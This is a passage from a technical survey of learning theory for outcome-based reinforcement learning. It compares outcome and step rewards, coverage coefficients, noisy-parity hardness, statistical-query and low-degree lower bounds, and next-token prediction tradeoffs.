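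### When every prefix is a separate state

For a language model, the last state and action contain the whole response, so only one trajectory passes through them. For a fixed prompt, the probability that a policy visits the pair $(s_H, a_H)$ is simply the probability that it writes that response. Since $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is a maximum over all steps, it is at least as large as the ratio at the last one:

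$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{s_H, a_H} \frac{d_H^{\pi}(s_H,a_H)}{d_H^{\mu}(s_H,a_H)} \;=\; \max_{\tau} \frac{\mathbb P_\pi(\tau)}{\mathbb P_\mu(\tau)} \;=\; C_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi).$$

Jia and colleagues show that the opposite inequality holds in every Markov decision process. The probability of visiting a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it. If no trajectory is more than $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ times as likely under $\pi$ as under $\mu$, then no state-action pair is either. When the states are prefixes, both inequalities hold, so the two ratios are equal.

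If the data policy picks tokens uniformly at random and the target policy always writes the one correct string, both ratios are $k^H$. The reward-fitting theorem then requires more than $k^H$ trajectories, and the argument about two hidden strings shows that a better proof could not avoid this. Poor coverage is the only problem, since a yes-or-no label for the whole string satisfies all the other assumptions. The label has no noise, lies between 0 and 1, and is a sum of step rewards that are zero except at the last step. Letting the learner choose which strings to score does not remove the problem, because *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a similar lower bound on reward queries for a uniform starting model.

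Step labels would not help here, because every label before the last would be zero whatever the correct string was. As Jia and colleagues concluded, learning from outcome labels requires at most a polynomial factor more samples than learning from step labels, but in this case both require exponentially many.

The same random strings can be excellent data when the reward at each step depends only on the position and the token, as in the earlier ten-action example. Under this stronger assumption about the reward, the learner can treat the position as the state, which lowers $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ from $k^H$ to at most $k$.

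Linear reward classes make a similar gain possible when the reward does depend on the prefix. Suppose each trajectory has a vector of $d$ features, $\phi(\tau)$, which is the sum of a feature vector for each step. Every candidate's total is a weighted sum of these features, so the error $F(\tau)$ of a fitted model is one too. Let $\phi_\pi$ be the average feature vector under $\pi$, and let $\Sigma = \mathbb E_\mu[\phi(\tau)\phi(\tau)^\top]$. If no feature is redundant, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

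$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[F]\big)^2 \;\le\; \big(\phi_\pi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi_\pi\big)\; \mathbb E_\mu[F^2].$$

The factor in brackets replaces $H C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ in the sharper lemma. It is small if the data vary enough in the feature directions that $\pi$ uses, even if $\mu$ has never generated any of the responses that $\pi$ would. For rewards that depend on position and token, with uniform data, the factor is at most $1 + H(k-1)$, which is 181 for twenty digits. Ren and Xie mention that such coverage conditions could replace theirs, but they keep the plain ratio for simplicity.

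This gain depends on realizability. If any of the $k^H$ strings might be correct, the class must contain $k^H$ different yes-or-no functions. None of them is a weighted sum of the others, so a linear class that contains them all needs $k^H$ features. A model with a few thousand features avoids the barrier only when the true reward is a weighted sum of those features.

### When the score is not a sum

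Ren and Xie construct a problem in which state-action coverage is good but the score is the product of the step rewards. It uses the chain from their bound for noisy sums, where a hidden string $\theta$ of $H$ bits determines which of two actions is right at each step. A step earns 1 if the action is right and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore 1 only if all $H$ actions are right, and a policy's value is the probability that this happens. The data policy again picks each action by a fair coin flip, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}} = 2$, but the labels contain no noise.

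For every learner there is some string $\theta$ for which the average shortfall from the best policy is at least

$$\tfrac14\left(1 - n\, 2^{1-H}\right).$$

The learner therefore needs more than $2^{H-2}$ trajectories to guarantee an average shortfall below $1/8$. That is about 262,000 for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40.

The proof first turns the learner's policy into a guess at $\theta$ by taking the more likely action at each step. If the guess is wrong at any step, the policy takes the right action there at most half the time. Its value is then at most $1/2$, which is at least $1/2$ below the best policy's value of 1. The datasets for two different strings agree unless one of those strings appears among the $n$ trajectories, which happens with probability at most $n\,2^{1-H}$. By the two-point method, the learner therefore guesses wrong in one of the two problems with probability at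 least $\frac12(1 - n\,2^{1-H})$. Multiplying this by the value gap of $1/2$ gives the theorem.

If the score were the sum of the same step rewards, 20 suitably varied noise-free totals would be enough to determine a string of length 20. With a label for every step, a single trajectory would be enough, because learning that an action is wrong also identifies the right one. This is a real gap between outcome labels and step labels, unlike the coverage failure above.

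This works only if the step labels score each action separately. If they scored prefixes instead, $n$ random trajectories would reveal only about $\log_2 n$ bits, for the same reason that a million random strings revealed only six digits in the earlier example.

The all-success problem is the same as the hidden-string problem with two possible digits. If the state contains the whole prefix, the product can be written as a sum in which the last step receives the full score, but $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ then rises from 2 to $2^H$. The definition of the state determines whether the additivity assumption or the coverage assumption fails, but the learner needs exponentially many trajectories either way.

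The lower bound also depends on how rarely the data policy succeeds. If the policy chose the right action 90% of the time, state-action concentrability would fall only from 2 to 1.1. But about one in eight 20-step trajectories would succeed, and a single success would reveal all of $\theta$.

### Which other scoring rules can be learned

Ren and Xie use two coefficients to identify scoring rules that a learner can handle. Let $R(\tau; r)$ be the score of a trajectory when a known rule combines the step rewards of a candidate $r$. The reward process coefficient is

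$$\kappa = \sup_{r \ne r'} \; \frac{\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb E_\mu\big[(r_h - r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_\mu\big[(R(\tau;r) - R(\tau;r'))^2\big]} .$$

If $\kappa$ is large, two candidates can disagree strongly about individual steps while giving almost the same scores. In the all-success problem, if two hidden strings differ in $m$ places, the numerator is $m$, because at each of those steps the action earns a reward under one string but not the other. The denominator is only $2^{1-H}$, because the scores differ only on the two correct trajectories. Strings that differ at every step therefore give $\kappa \ge H\,2^{H-1}$, or about 10 million for 20 steps.

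When the goal is to recover the step rewards themselves, $\kappa$ largely determines how many trajectories are needed. If scores lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, least squares recovers the step rewards with a total squared error of order $\kappa V_{\max}^2 L/n$, where $L$ is again the logarithmic size of the class. Ren and Xie use the two-point method to prove a lower bound with the same dependence on $\kappa$. They add Gaussian noise to the scores and count the trajectories needed to tell two candidates apart.

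The other coefficient, $\chi$, measures what a learner loses when it plans backwards from the last step. Ren and Xie require that the score from step $h$ onwards has the form

$$R_h = a(r_h)\, R_{h+1} + b(r_h),$$

where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and neither function changes too fast. For a sum, $a = 1$ and $b(r_h) = r_h$. For a product, $a(r_h) = r_h$ and $b = 0$. The learner estimates the value of an action by putting a candidate reward and an estimate of the later score into this formula. The Bellman inverse coefficient $\chi$ is the largest possible ratio between squared differences in the step rewards and the resulting squared differences in these values.

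For sums, $\chi$ is 1, because adding an amount to a step reward adds the same amount to the value. For products, a change at one step is multiplied by the probability of success at all later steps. If a policy gets each later step right with probability $p$, $\chi$ can be as large as $p^{-2H}$. With $H = 20$ steps, this is about 68 for $p = 0.9$ and about $10^{12}$ for $p = 0.5$.

Under these conditions, and with suitable reward and value classes, a generalised version of OPAC has an error of order

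$$V_{\max}^2 \Lambda \left( \sqrt{\frac{\kappa H^2 C_{\mathrm{sa}}}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\chi H^4}{n}} \right),$$

where $\Lambda$ limits how fast $a$ and $b$ can change and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ refers to the best policy. The number of trajectories is polynomial in $H$ if all of these quantities are.

A small coefficient guarantees efficient learning, but learning can also be efficient when the coefficient is large. For sums, $\kappa$ is infinite if the class contains two candidates that differ only by moving reward from one step to another, because its denominator is then zero. The learner can still compare policies correctly in this case. Ren and Xie point out that a separate argument for sums gives the same bound as $\kappa = 1$.

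Ren and Xie also consider a score equal to the largest reward on the trajectory. If the last step always earns 1 and every earlier step earns less, the score is always 1 and gives no information about the earlier rewards. They take the resulting infinite $\kappa$ as an obstacle to learning. But if the goal is also to maximise the largest reward, the learner does not need to know the earlier rewards, because every policy that the data cover is already optimal.

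Their "game over" rule causes a more harmful loss of information. It adds up rewards through the first one that is not positive and ignores the rest. A ten-step run that earns 1, 1 and then $-1$ scores 1, and so does one that earns 0.1 at every step. The score does not show whether a run failed at the third step or made slow progress throughout. The theorem does not cover this rule, because $a$ jumps from 0 to 1 as the reward becomes positive.

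### When adding rewards destroys their structure

In a large environment, a learner that sees step rewards can sometimes learn without good coverage, because it can use a simple formula to predict the rewards of actions it has never tried. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* shows that a learner can lose this advantage when it sees only outcome labels. The example has only two steps, the score is an ordinary sum, and the learner knows the transitions and chooses its own actions.

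The construction starts with a set of $N = (3/2)^{d/2}$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, any two of which have an inner product of at most $2/3$. One of them, $v$, is hidden. The learner's first action is to choose a vector $a$ from the set, and the next state is $a$ itself. The second action has no effect. The average rewards at the two steps are

$$r_1 = \tfrac13\Big[1 + \langle a, v\rangle + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle a,v\rangle - \tfrac23\big)\Big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\Big[1 - \langle a, v\rangle\Big],$$

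where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Both are generalised linear functions, meaning that each applies a fixed curve to the inner product $\langle a, v\rangle$. The curve for $r_1$ always rises and the curve for $r_2$ always falls, and neither is ever close to flat.

With step rewards, the learner can use the second reward, $r_2$, alone. On average, $1 - 3r_2$ equals $\langle a, v\rangle$, so every action gives a noisy linear measurement of $v$. This makes the task a linear bandit, a one-step problem in which the average reward is a linear function of the action. Known algorithms come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

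With an outcome label, the linear parts cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle a, v\rangle - \tfrac23\big).$$

The total is $2/3$ for every action except $v$, for which it is $7/9$. The label is 1 with this probability and 0 otherwise. A learner that sees only these labels effectively faces a ReLU bandit, a one-step problem whose reward has the form on the right-hand side. If the learner could solve the two-step problem quickly, it could solve the bandit equally quickly, but earlier work showed that ReLU bandits can require exponentially many attempts.

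This problem is again hard because it produces almost the same data as another, in which every action, including $v$, earns a label of 1 with probability $2/3$. The labels have the same distribution in both problems until the learner tries $v$. Even then, each label provides only about 0.03 nats of evidence, so the learner must try $v$ on the order of 30 times to notice the difference. The labels for other actions have the same distribution whichever vector is hidden, so the learner can't use them to direct its search towards $v$ and has to test a constant fraction of all $N$ actions.

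Any learner that comes within 0.1 of the best policy with probability at least $3/4$ therefore needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$. With $d = 100$, there are about 640 million vectors to search. The bound for step rewards is about a million episodes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The polynomial theorem for online learners gives no useful bound here because it depends on coverability. Each of the $N$ first actions leads to a different state, so no data distribution can cover them all well, and coverability is at least $N$. A learner that sees step rewards gets around this by using the linear form of $r_2$, which is not visible in outcome labels. The exponential growth is in the dimension $d$, not the horizon, which stays at two steps.

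### Fitting the reward before exploring

An online learner that fits its reward model before it explores can get stuck even in a tiny problem. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two steps, one state at each step and two actions, $x$ and $y$. The action taken at the first step does not matter. The reward class contains only two candidates.

| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2, action $x$ | Step 2, action $y$ | Total with $x$ | Total with $y$ |
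|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the learner has only tried $y$ at step 2, every total it has observed is 0.39, which both candidates fit exactly. If the fit selects the wrong one, $y$ looks better than $x$, so the learner chooses $y$ again. It then observes another 0.39, which gives no reason to change the fit, so it loses 0.01 in every episode.

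Optimistic exploration does not solve the problem. In the example, the learner has four candidate value functions. It keeps those that are reasonably consistent with the fitted rewards and follows the one that predicts the highest total. That function predicts 0.59 and favors $y$. The two functions that favor $x$ are no more consistent with the fitted rewards, so the learner cannot reject the first function while keeping either of them.

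This result does not apply to every learner. The proof also assumes that the fitting step always returns the wrong candidate when both fit equally well. A learner that searches for rewards and values together avoids this failure. Once it has enough data to reject inconsistent pairs, two pairs remain. The pair with the true rewards predicts a best score of 0.40, and the pair with the wrong rewards predicts 0.39. The learner follows the higher prediction and tries $x$. The score of 0.40 then rules out the wrong rewards, which predicted 0.38 for $x$.

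## When fitting the reward model is the hard computation

The least-squares guarantee assumes the best-fitting reward function is already known. Finding that function can take impractically long, even when the data are enough to identify it. In a standard example from computational learning theory, the reward depends on a parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even.

### A reward hidden in a parity

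A trajectory consists of $H$ bits, $x_1, \ldots, x_H$, which the data policy chooses by fair coin flips. The state is the prefix, as in text. The outcome is 1 if the bits at positions in a hidden subset $S$ include an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Noise then flips each recorded outcome with probability $\eta < 1/2$.

This outcome is a sum of step rewards. Let $p_h$ be the parity of the relevant bits among the first $h$, with $p_0 = 0$. Then

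$$r_h = p_h - p_{h-1}, \qquad \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h = p_H .$$

The reward for a step is 1 if the step makes the running parity odd, $-1$ if it makes the parity even again, and 0 if it leaves the parity unchanged. For example, if $S = \{2, 3, 5\}$ and the string is 01101, the running parity is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, so the step rewards are 0, 1, $-1$, 0, 1 and the total is 1.

The data cover an optimal policy well. This policy flips fair coins except at the last position in $S$, where it picks the bit that makes the count odd. It earns 1 every time and produces no string more than twice as often as the data policy does, so even the trajectory concentrability is only 2.

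A modest number of labels also identifies $S$. Any two different subsets give different parities on exactly half of all strings. A wrong subset therefore agrees with half of the noisy labels on average, while the true one agrees with a fraction $1-\eta$. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all $2^H$ subsets, the true subset has the fewest mismatches with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

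$$n \;\ge\; \frac{8\,(H \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))}{(1-2\eta)^2} .$$

For $H = 100$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 924 labels. A label with 10% noise carries at most 0.53 bits, and the subset contains 100 bits of information, so any learner needs at least about 190 labels to identify the subset reliably.

### What the fit costs

Predictions and labels are both 0 or 1, so the squared error counts mismatches. Exhaustive fitting compares $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, subsets, which takes 40 trillion years at a billion subsets a second.

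Finding $S$ is much faster when the labels have no noise. Each labelled string gives one linear equation, modulo 2, in the $H$ unknown bits that indicate which positions belong to $S$. Shoshani and Shamir point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds $S$ from a number of labels proportional to $H$. But a single false label among the equations it uses can make the answer wrong.

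The learner can try random batches of 100 equations until one contains no false label. With $\eta = 0.1$, about one batch in 38,000 is clean, and about 29% of clean batches have a unique solution, so the search takes roughly 130,000 attempts. A computer can finish these in seconds. The right subset is easy to recognise because it agrees with about 90% of all the labels. But at $H = 1{,}000$, only one batch in $6 \times 10^{45}$ is clean.

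Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published a method in 2003 whose running time grows more slowly with $H$. It adds pairs of labelled strings modulo 2, labels included, which gives new valid examples with noisier labels. For $H = 100$, the learner can divide the positions into five blocks of 20. It adds together strings that agree on the first block, which turns that block into zeros. After four such rounds only the last block remains, and each surviving string is the sum of 16 original ones. Its label is correct with probability 0.514 instead of 0.9. If the sums were independent, about 190,000 of them would be enough to identify the correct subset of the last block among the $2^{20}$ possibilities. Each round also uses up to a million strings, so the learner needs about 4.4 million at the start. This is far more data than the minimum, but it makes the computation feasible.

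The fastest known algorithm for large subsets takes about $2^{H/\log H}$ steps, according to *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (Beretta, 2025). For $H = 1{,}000$ that is around $2^{100}$ steps, ignoring constants in the exponent, even though about 8,700 labels are enough to determine the answer. Small subsets are much easier to find. If the learner knows that $S$ contains three of 100 positions, it has only 161,700 candidates to check.

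A learner that needs only one good string can avoid fitting the reward model. It can copy any string with label 1, which has an odd count with probability $1-\eta$. Copying fails if a prompt supplies the first $H-1$ bits, the learner chooses only the last bit, and the last position is in $S$. The learner then has to predict the parity of each new prompt to choose well.

### Labels on the running parity

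Suppose instead that each step has its own label, the running parity $p_h$, and that noise flips each label independently with probability $\eta$. The learner can now determine $S$ one position at a time, from left to right. Once it knows which of the first $h-1$ positions belong to $S$, it can compute $p_{h-1}$ exactly and compare it with the noisy label for $p_h$. On trajectories with $x_h = 1$, the two should differ if $h$ is in $S$ and agree if it is not, so the learner takes a majority vote over those trajectories to determine whether $h$ is in $S$.

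The learner now needs on the order of $\log(H/\delta)/(1-2\eta)^2$ trajectories. For $H = 100$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, 63 are enough. Running-parity labels are as informative at the last step as at the first, unlike the prefix scores for the hidden string of digits, so the learner does not need to choose its own strings.

| Method, for $H = 100$ | Noise | Trajectories | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
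| Exhaustive fit to outcomes | 10% | 924 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ subsets |
| Elimination on random batches | 10% | about 1,000 | on the order of $10^5$ eliminations |
| Cancelling blocks of bits | 10% | about 4.4 million | four rounds of additions, then $2^{20}$ subsets per block |
| Elimination on outcomes | none | about 110 | one elimination |
| Votes on running parities | 10% | 63 | 100 majority votes |

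Outcome labels require only about 15 times as many trajectories as step labels here, consistent with the polynomial gap that Jia and colleagues found. The difference in running time is much larger, because fitting the reward model to step labels takes time roughly proportional to $nH$, while every known method for noisy outcome labels takes more than polynomial time.

### Reductions from noisy parity

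The gap is only as certain as the unproven claim that no faster method exists. A reduction shows that a fast algorithm for the new problem would also give one for an older problem that researchers believe is hard. For the parity reward, the reduction is immediate because fitting the reward model is the problem known as learning parity with noise. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a uniformly random subset with constant probability when $H$ is large.

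Using a different kind of reward model would not help. Suppose a neural network predicts the noiseless outcome of a random string with an error rate below 25%. A step in Beretta's proofs extracts the subset $S$ from an accurate predictor. The learner takes random strings, flips bit $j$ in each, and checks whether the prediction changes. The predictions before and after the flip are both correct more than half the time, so the prediction usually changes if $j$ is in $S$ and usually doesn't otherwise. Any fast way to train such a network would therefore break the assumption.

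Reductions can also connect problems that look less alike. Beretta considers a learner that sees unlabelled strings and must estimate their distribution, which depends on only a few of the bits. If we keep only the strings with one label from noisy parity data, they favour one parity on $S$, so learning their distribution reveals $S$. Beretta also proves the reverse reduction, so at noise rates close to one half the two problems are equally hard up to factors polynomial in $H$ and $2^{|S|}$.

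Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, distinguishes two kinds of hardness proofs. The first applies only to learners that must state their answer in a particular form, and often needs only the assumption that P ≠ NP. The second applies to any predictor but needs stronger assumptions about random instances.

In *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026), ten Cate shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a parity that fits 51% of the labels, even when some parity fits 99%. This theorem assumes that the errors can be in the worst possible places and that the algorithm must output a parity. The noisy-parity assumption implies hardness even when the errors are random and the output can take any form, but it is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

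A reduction can be misleading when real data differ from the hard distribution. Suppose the data policy chose 1 nine times out of ten instead of flipping fair coins, and $S$ had ten members. Only the relevant bits would then be correlated with the outcome. The correlations would be slight, but several thousand labels would be enough to find $S$ one position at a time, even with 10% noise.

### The assumption in 2026

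*Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, May 2026) described the constant-noise case of learning parity with noise as conjecturally hard, and ten Cate still listed learning parity with noise as open in September 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) catalogues results from an unreleased OpenAI model. As of 7 October, none of its 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science has a title about noisy parity.

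OpenAI's models proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis false that autumn, as Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). The hypothesis held that a basic satisfiability problem takes time exponential in its number of variables. Beretta cites a lower bound on learning functions of a few variables that assumed a randomised version of the hypothesis, so that bound is no longer supported. The noisy-parity assumption does not depend on the hypothesis. It rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman was already faster than exponential.

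The closest results concern learning with errors (LWE), a relative of noisy parity that uses arithmetic modulo a number larger than 2. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes about $2^{H/\ln\ln H}$ steps for some ranges of modulus and error, where $H$ is the number of unknowns. The moduli grow with $H$, so the theorem does not cover parities. In November, an AI system discovered a quantum algorithm for two structured versions of LWE. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning $H$ to a power of $\log H$, and that generic LWE apparently remains unbroken.

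Work on quantum algorithms for parity itself has so far dealt with easier noise than the standard assumption, which allows a constant fraction of labels to be false in no pattern. *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026) considers errors that follow a known pattern, such as at most one false label in each group.

The assumption's status is therefore unchanged, but the main evidence for it is that nobody has found a fast algorithm. That evidence is weaker now that AI systems find algorithms that people had missed for years.

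### Lower bounds for statistical queries

Another way to argue for hardness is to restrict the learner and prove a lower bound without unproven assumptions. In Kearns's statistical-query model, the learner submits a function of a string and its label, and an oracle returns its average to within a tolerance $\tau$. The learner never sees an individual labelled string. Gradient descent roughly fits this model because each gradient is an average over examples.

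Parities are very hard to learn from averages. If a learner asks how often bit 7 agrees with the label, the answer is one half unless $S$ contains position 7 and nothing else. The same happens with more elaborate queries. Write labels as $\pm 1$ and take any query with values between $-1$ and 1. For each subset $S$, let $c_S$ be the difference between the query's average under the parity of $S$ and its average under coin-flip labels. Different parities are uncorrelated, which implies

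$$\sum_S c_S^2 \le 1 .$$

Therefore, $|c_S|$ can exceed $\tau$ for at most $1/\tau^2$ subsets $S$. For the others, the oracle may give the same answer as it would for coin-flip labels. With $\tau = 0.001$, roughly the accuracy of an average over a million labels, each query rules out at most a million subsets. For $H = 100$, identifying the right subset can take more than $10^{24}$ queries.

This calculation does not use the noise, so it gives the same bound at $\eta = 0$, where Gaussian elimination needs about 110 labels and almost no time. The bound does not apply to elimination because elimination combines individual examples exactly and never takes an average. Noivirt and colleagues give another polynomial-time learner for the noiseless problem, which usually returns the same parity on two independent datasets if both runs use the same internal random numbers. A statistical-query bound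 is therefore good evidence that a certain style of training will fail, but weak evidence that the problem itself is hard.

Shoshani and Shamir identify two further weaknesses in the bound. It allows the oracle's errors to be adversarial, whereas errors in real training are mostly random. It also shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, so an algorithm could still succeed on a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits.

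Shoshani and Shamir's theorem closes both gaps for one kind of network. It covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained from random initial weights by gradient descent with random perturbations. Such a network can compute the parity exactly with $|S|+1$ hidden units. Even so, for any fixed and sufficiently large $S$, training makes almost no progress unless the number of steps or another parameter is exponential in $|S|$. The gradients are so small that the weights move almost as they would under the random perturbations alone. The theorem still depends on the network and its initial weights. They note that stochastic gradient descent can learn any parity with a contrived network that in effect carries out Gaussian elimination.

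### Low-degree polynomials and their counterexamples

The low-degree method considers a different restricted class of algorithms. The task is to tell whether a dataset comes from a planted distribution $P$, which contains a hidden pattern, or from a null distribution $Q$, which does not. An algorithm in this class computes a polynomial $f$ of the data. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, define the advantage of polynomials up to degree $D$ as

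$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}(P, Q) = \max_{\deg f \le D} \frac{\mathbb E_P[f] - \mathbb E_Q[f]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q(f)}} .$$

If the advantage stays bounded for degrees somewhat above the logarithm of the input size, researchers take this as evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two apart.

For parities, the null distribution pairs random strings with coin-flip labels. If all bits and labels are written as $\pm 1$, every polynomial is a weighted sum of products of bits and labels. In the planted data, such a product can have a nonzero average only if, for each label it contains, it also contains every relevant bit of the same string. If $S$ has 50 members, a product containing a label therefore needs degree at least 51 to have a nonzero average, so the advantage is exactly zero up to degree 50.

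This argument does not use the noise either, so its prediction for noiseless parity is again wrong. Hopkins's precise version of the low-degree conjecture added conditions meant to exclude such cases. The problem must remain solvable when a constant fraction of the data is randomized, which defeats ordinary elimination. The null distribution must be uniform, and the planted distribution must stay the same under any relabelling of the items, such as the vertices of a graph, so that an algorithm can't rely on a few special positions.

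Those conditions turned out to be too weak. Buhai and colleagues constructed random graphs with $m$ vertices in which polynomials of degree up to nearly $m$ have zero advantage. Under the broad form of the conjecture, detecting the pattern should take nearly exponential time, but their algorithm takes $m^{O(\log m)}$ time and tolerates noise. It uses list decoding, a technique that recovers a short list of possible messages from a badly corrupted encoding. Wein therefore described Hopkins's conjecture as refuted in 2025, but the version about polynomial-time algorithms was still open.

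In July, Mao (2026) disproved that version in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. In Mao's graphs, every set of up to about $(\log m)^2$ edges has exactly the same distribution as independent coin flips, and a variant of the construction raises the exponent to any larger whole number. A test can still detect the pattern in time proportional to $m^2$, even after a small constant fraction of the edges is randomized.

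To create the pattern, each vertex is given a hidden point, and each edge is computed from the points at its two ends using low-degree polynomials modulo 2. The test takes a small part of the table of edges and multiplies some of its rows together, entry by entry. It then uses Gaussian elimination to compute the rank of the resulting table, which is the number of linearly independent columns. In a planted graph, the products are still polynomials of fairly low degree, so the columns fit into a space of small dimension and the rank is below its maximum. In a random graph, the rank is almost always full. Noise in the planted graph damages many columns, but enough remain intact to keep the rank from being full.

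Both refutations rely on a hidden error-correcting code with a known algebraic structure. Noisy parity amounts to decoding a random code, for which nobody knows a comparable method, so neither refutation gives an algorithm for it. But they weaken the general inference from a low-degree bound to hardness, because a reward that depends on its inputs through some hidden algebraic rule could satisfy the bound and still be easy to fit. Mao suggests that a correct conjecture needs another condition. One strong candidate is that the planted distribution is unchanged by every rearrangement of its coordinates. Mao reports that under this condition, a vanishing advantage up to a sufficiently high degree means that no algorithm, however long it runs, can detect the pattern after noise, which makes the barrier statistical instead of computational.

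### Exploration when regression is easy

Neural networks often fit complicated functions well, so hard fitting problems seem less common in practice than in theory. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore ask in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* whether reinforcement learning remains hard when the corresponding prediction problem is easier.

The setting is a block Markov decision process. The environment has few hidden states, but the learner sees only a rich observation, such as an image, that the current hidden state produces at random. An unknown decoding function, from a known class $\Phi$, maps each observation to its hidden state. The regression problem is to predict a yes-or-no label whose average depends only on the hidden state. Both regression and reinforcement learning need a number of samples polynomial in $\log|\Phi|$ and the size of the hidden process. But the general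 algorithms take time that grows with $|\Phi|$ itself, which for neural networks is exponential in the number of neurons.

The first theorem concerns exploration without rewards, where the learner has to find policies that together reach every reachable part of the environment. For any fixed exponent $C$, there is a family of environments in which exploration takes longer than regression by a factor of at least

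$$\big(H \cdot k \cdot N \cdot \log|\Phi|\big)^C,$$

where $N$ is the number of hidden states. The regression data have to be of a kind that some policy in one of these environments could produce.

The proof uses noisy parities at two noise levels. Regression in these environments is no harder than a parity problem with little noise, while exploration is at least as hard as one with noise close to one half. The proof assumes that the time needed to learn a parity at a noise rate of $1/2 - \delta$ grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\delta$. By the earlier formula, the number of labels needed grows only as $H/\delta^2$, so the extra difficulty is computational. Observations from the same trajectory depend on one another, unlike the examples in the standard parity problem, so Golowich and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard when the noise has weak dependencies within small batches.

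The second theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards. It shows that no efficient algorithm works for all block decision processes, even if the learner has an oracle for the regression problem whose running time is not counted. The result rests on an assumption about pseudorandom permutations, which are shuffles that no fast algorithm can tell from random ones. Earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning in this setting is at least as hard as regression, so fitting a predictor quickly is necessary but not sufficient. The learner must also decide which policy to run next and which labels to predict, without ever seeing the hidden states in its data.

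These results concern specially built environments. Golowich and colleagues also find natural special cases in which an efficient regression method does give efficient reinforcement learning.

### Long sequences and an imperfect model class

Noisy parity is hard even though the true function is in the learner's class. A problem can also become hard because the true function is missing from it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this for models that learn to imitate sequences of $H$ tokens. The learner sees $n$ sequences from an unknown source $\pi^\star$ and returns a model $\hat\pi$. The aim is a guarantee of the form

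$$D^2(\hat\pi, \pi^\star) \;\le\; C_{\mathrm{apx}} \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \pi^\star) + \varepsilon_n^2,$$

where $\Pi$ is the model class and $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks as the data grow. $D$ is the Hellinger distance between distributions over whole sequences. For any outcome reward between 0 and 1, the average reward of $\hat\pi$ is at most $D(\hat\pi, \pi^\star)$ below that of the source.

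If the class contains the source, the minimum is zero and ordinary next-token training has an error bound that does not grow with $H$. For linear models with fixed features, gradient ascent also finds a good solution in polynomial time. If the class does not contain the source, the factor $C_{\mathrm{apx}}$ matters. With unlimited computation, it can be a constant regardless of sequence length. But every training objective that sums a separate loss for each token has a factor of order $H$ in the worst case, and Rohatgi and colleagues give a modified objective that matches this factor up to logarithms.

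Suppose $H = 1{,}000$ and the best model in the class has a squared distance of $10^{-4}$ from the source. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner with unlimited computation can guarantee a loss in average reward of at most about 0.01. The token-by-token guarantee bounds the squared distance only by 0.1, and therefore the loss by about 0.32. More data will not close this gap, because it comes from the term that does not shrink with $n$.

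Other efficient algorithms can do better, but only to a limited extent. For linear models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm achieves a factor that grows more slowly than every power of $H$. This doesn't rule out a factor such as $\sqrt H$. They also show that when there are only two possible tokens, more computation can improve accuracy. For any constant $K$, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of about $H/K$, though its running time increases with $K$. In the example, $K = 10$ would lower the guaranteed loss from about 0.32 to 0.1.

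## How many reward queries training on outcomes needs

A learner that trains on outcome rewards gets its labels by attempting prompts and requesting scores. If nearly all attempts fail, it can run out of queries long before it runs out of computing time. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu bounded the number of queries the learner needs, in a setting simple enough that their upper and lower bounds nearly match. The number of queries depends mainly on how often the base model already writes the correct response.

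### A linear model with one correct response per prompt

The language model in their analysis scores each possible next token with a linear function. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_H)$,

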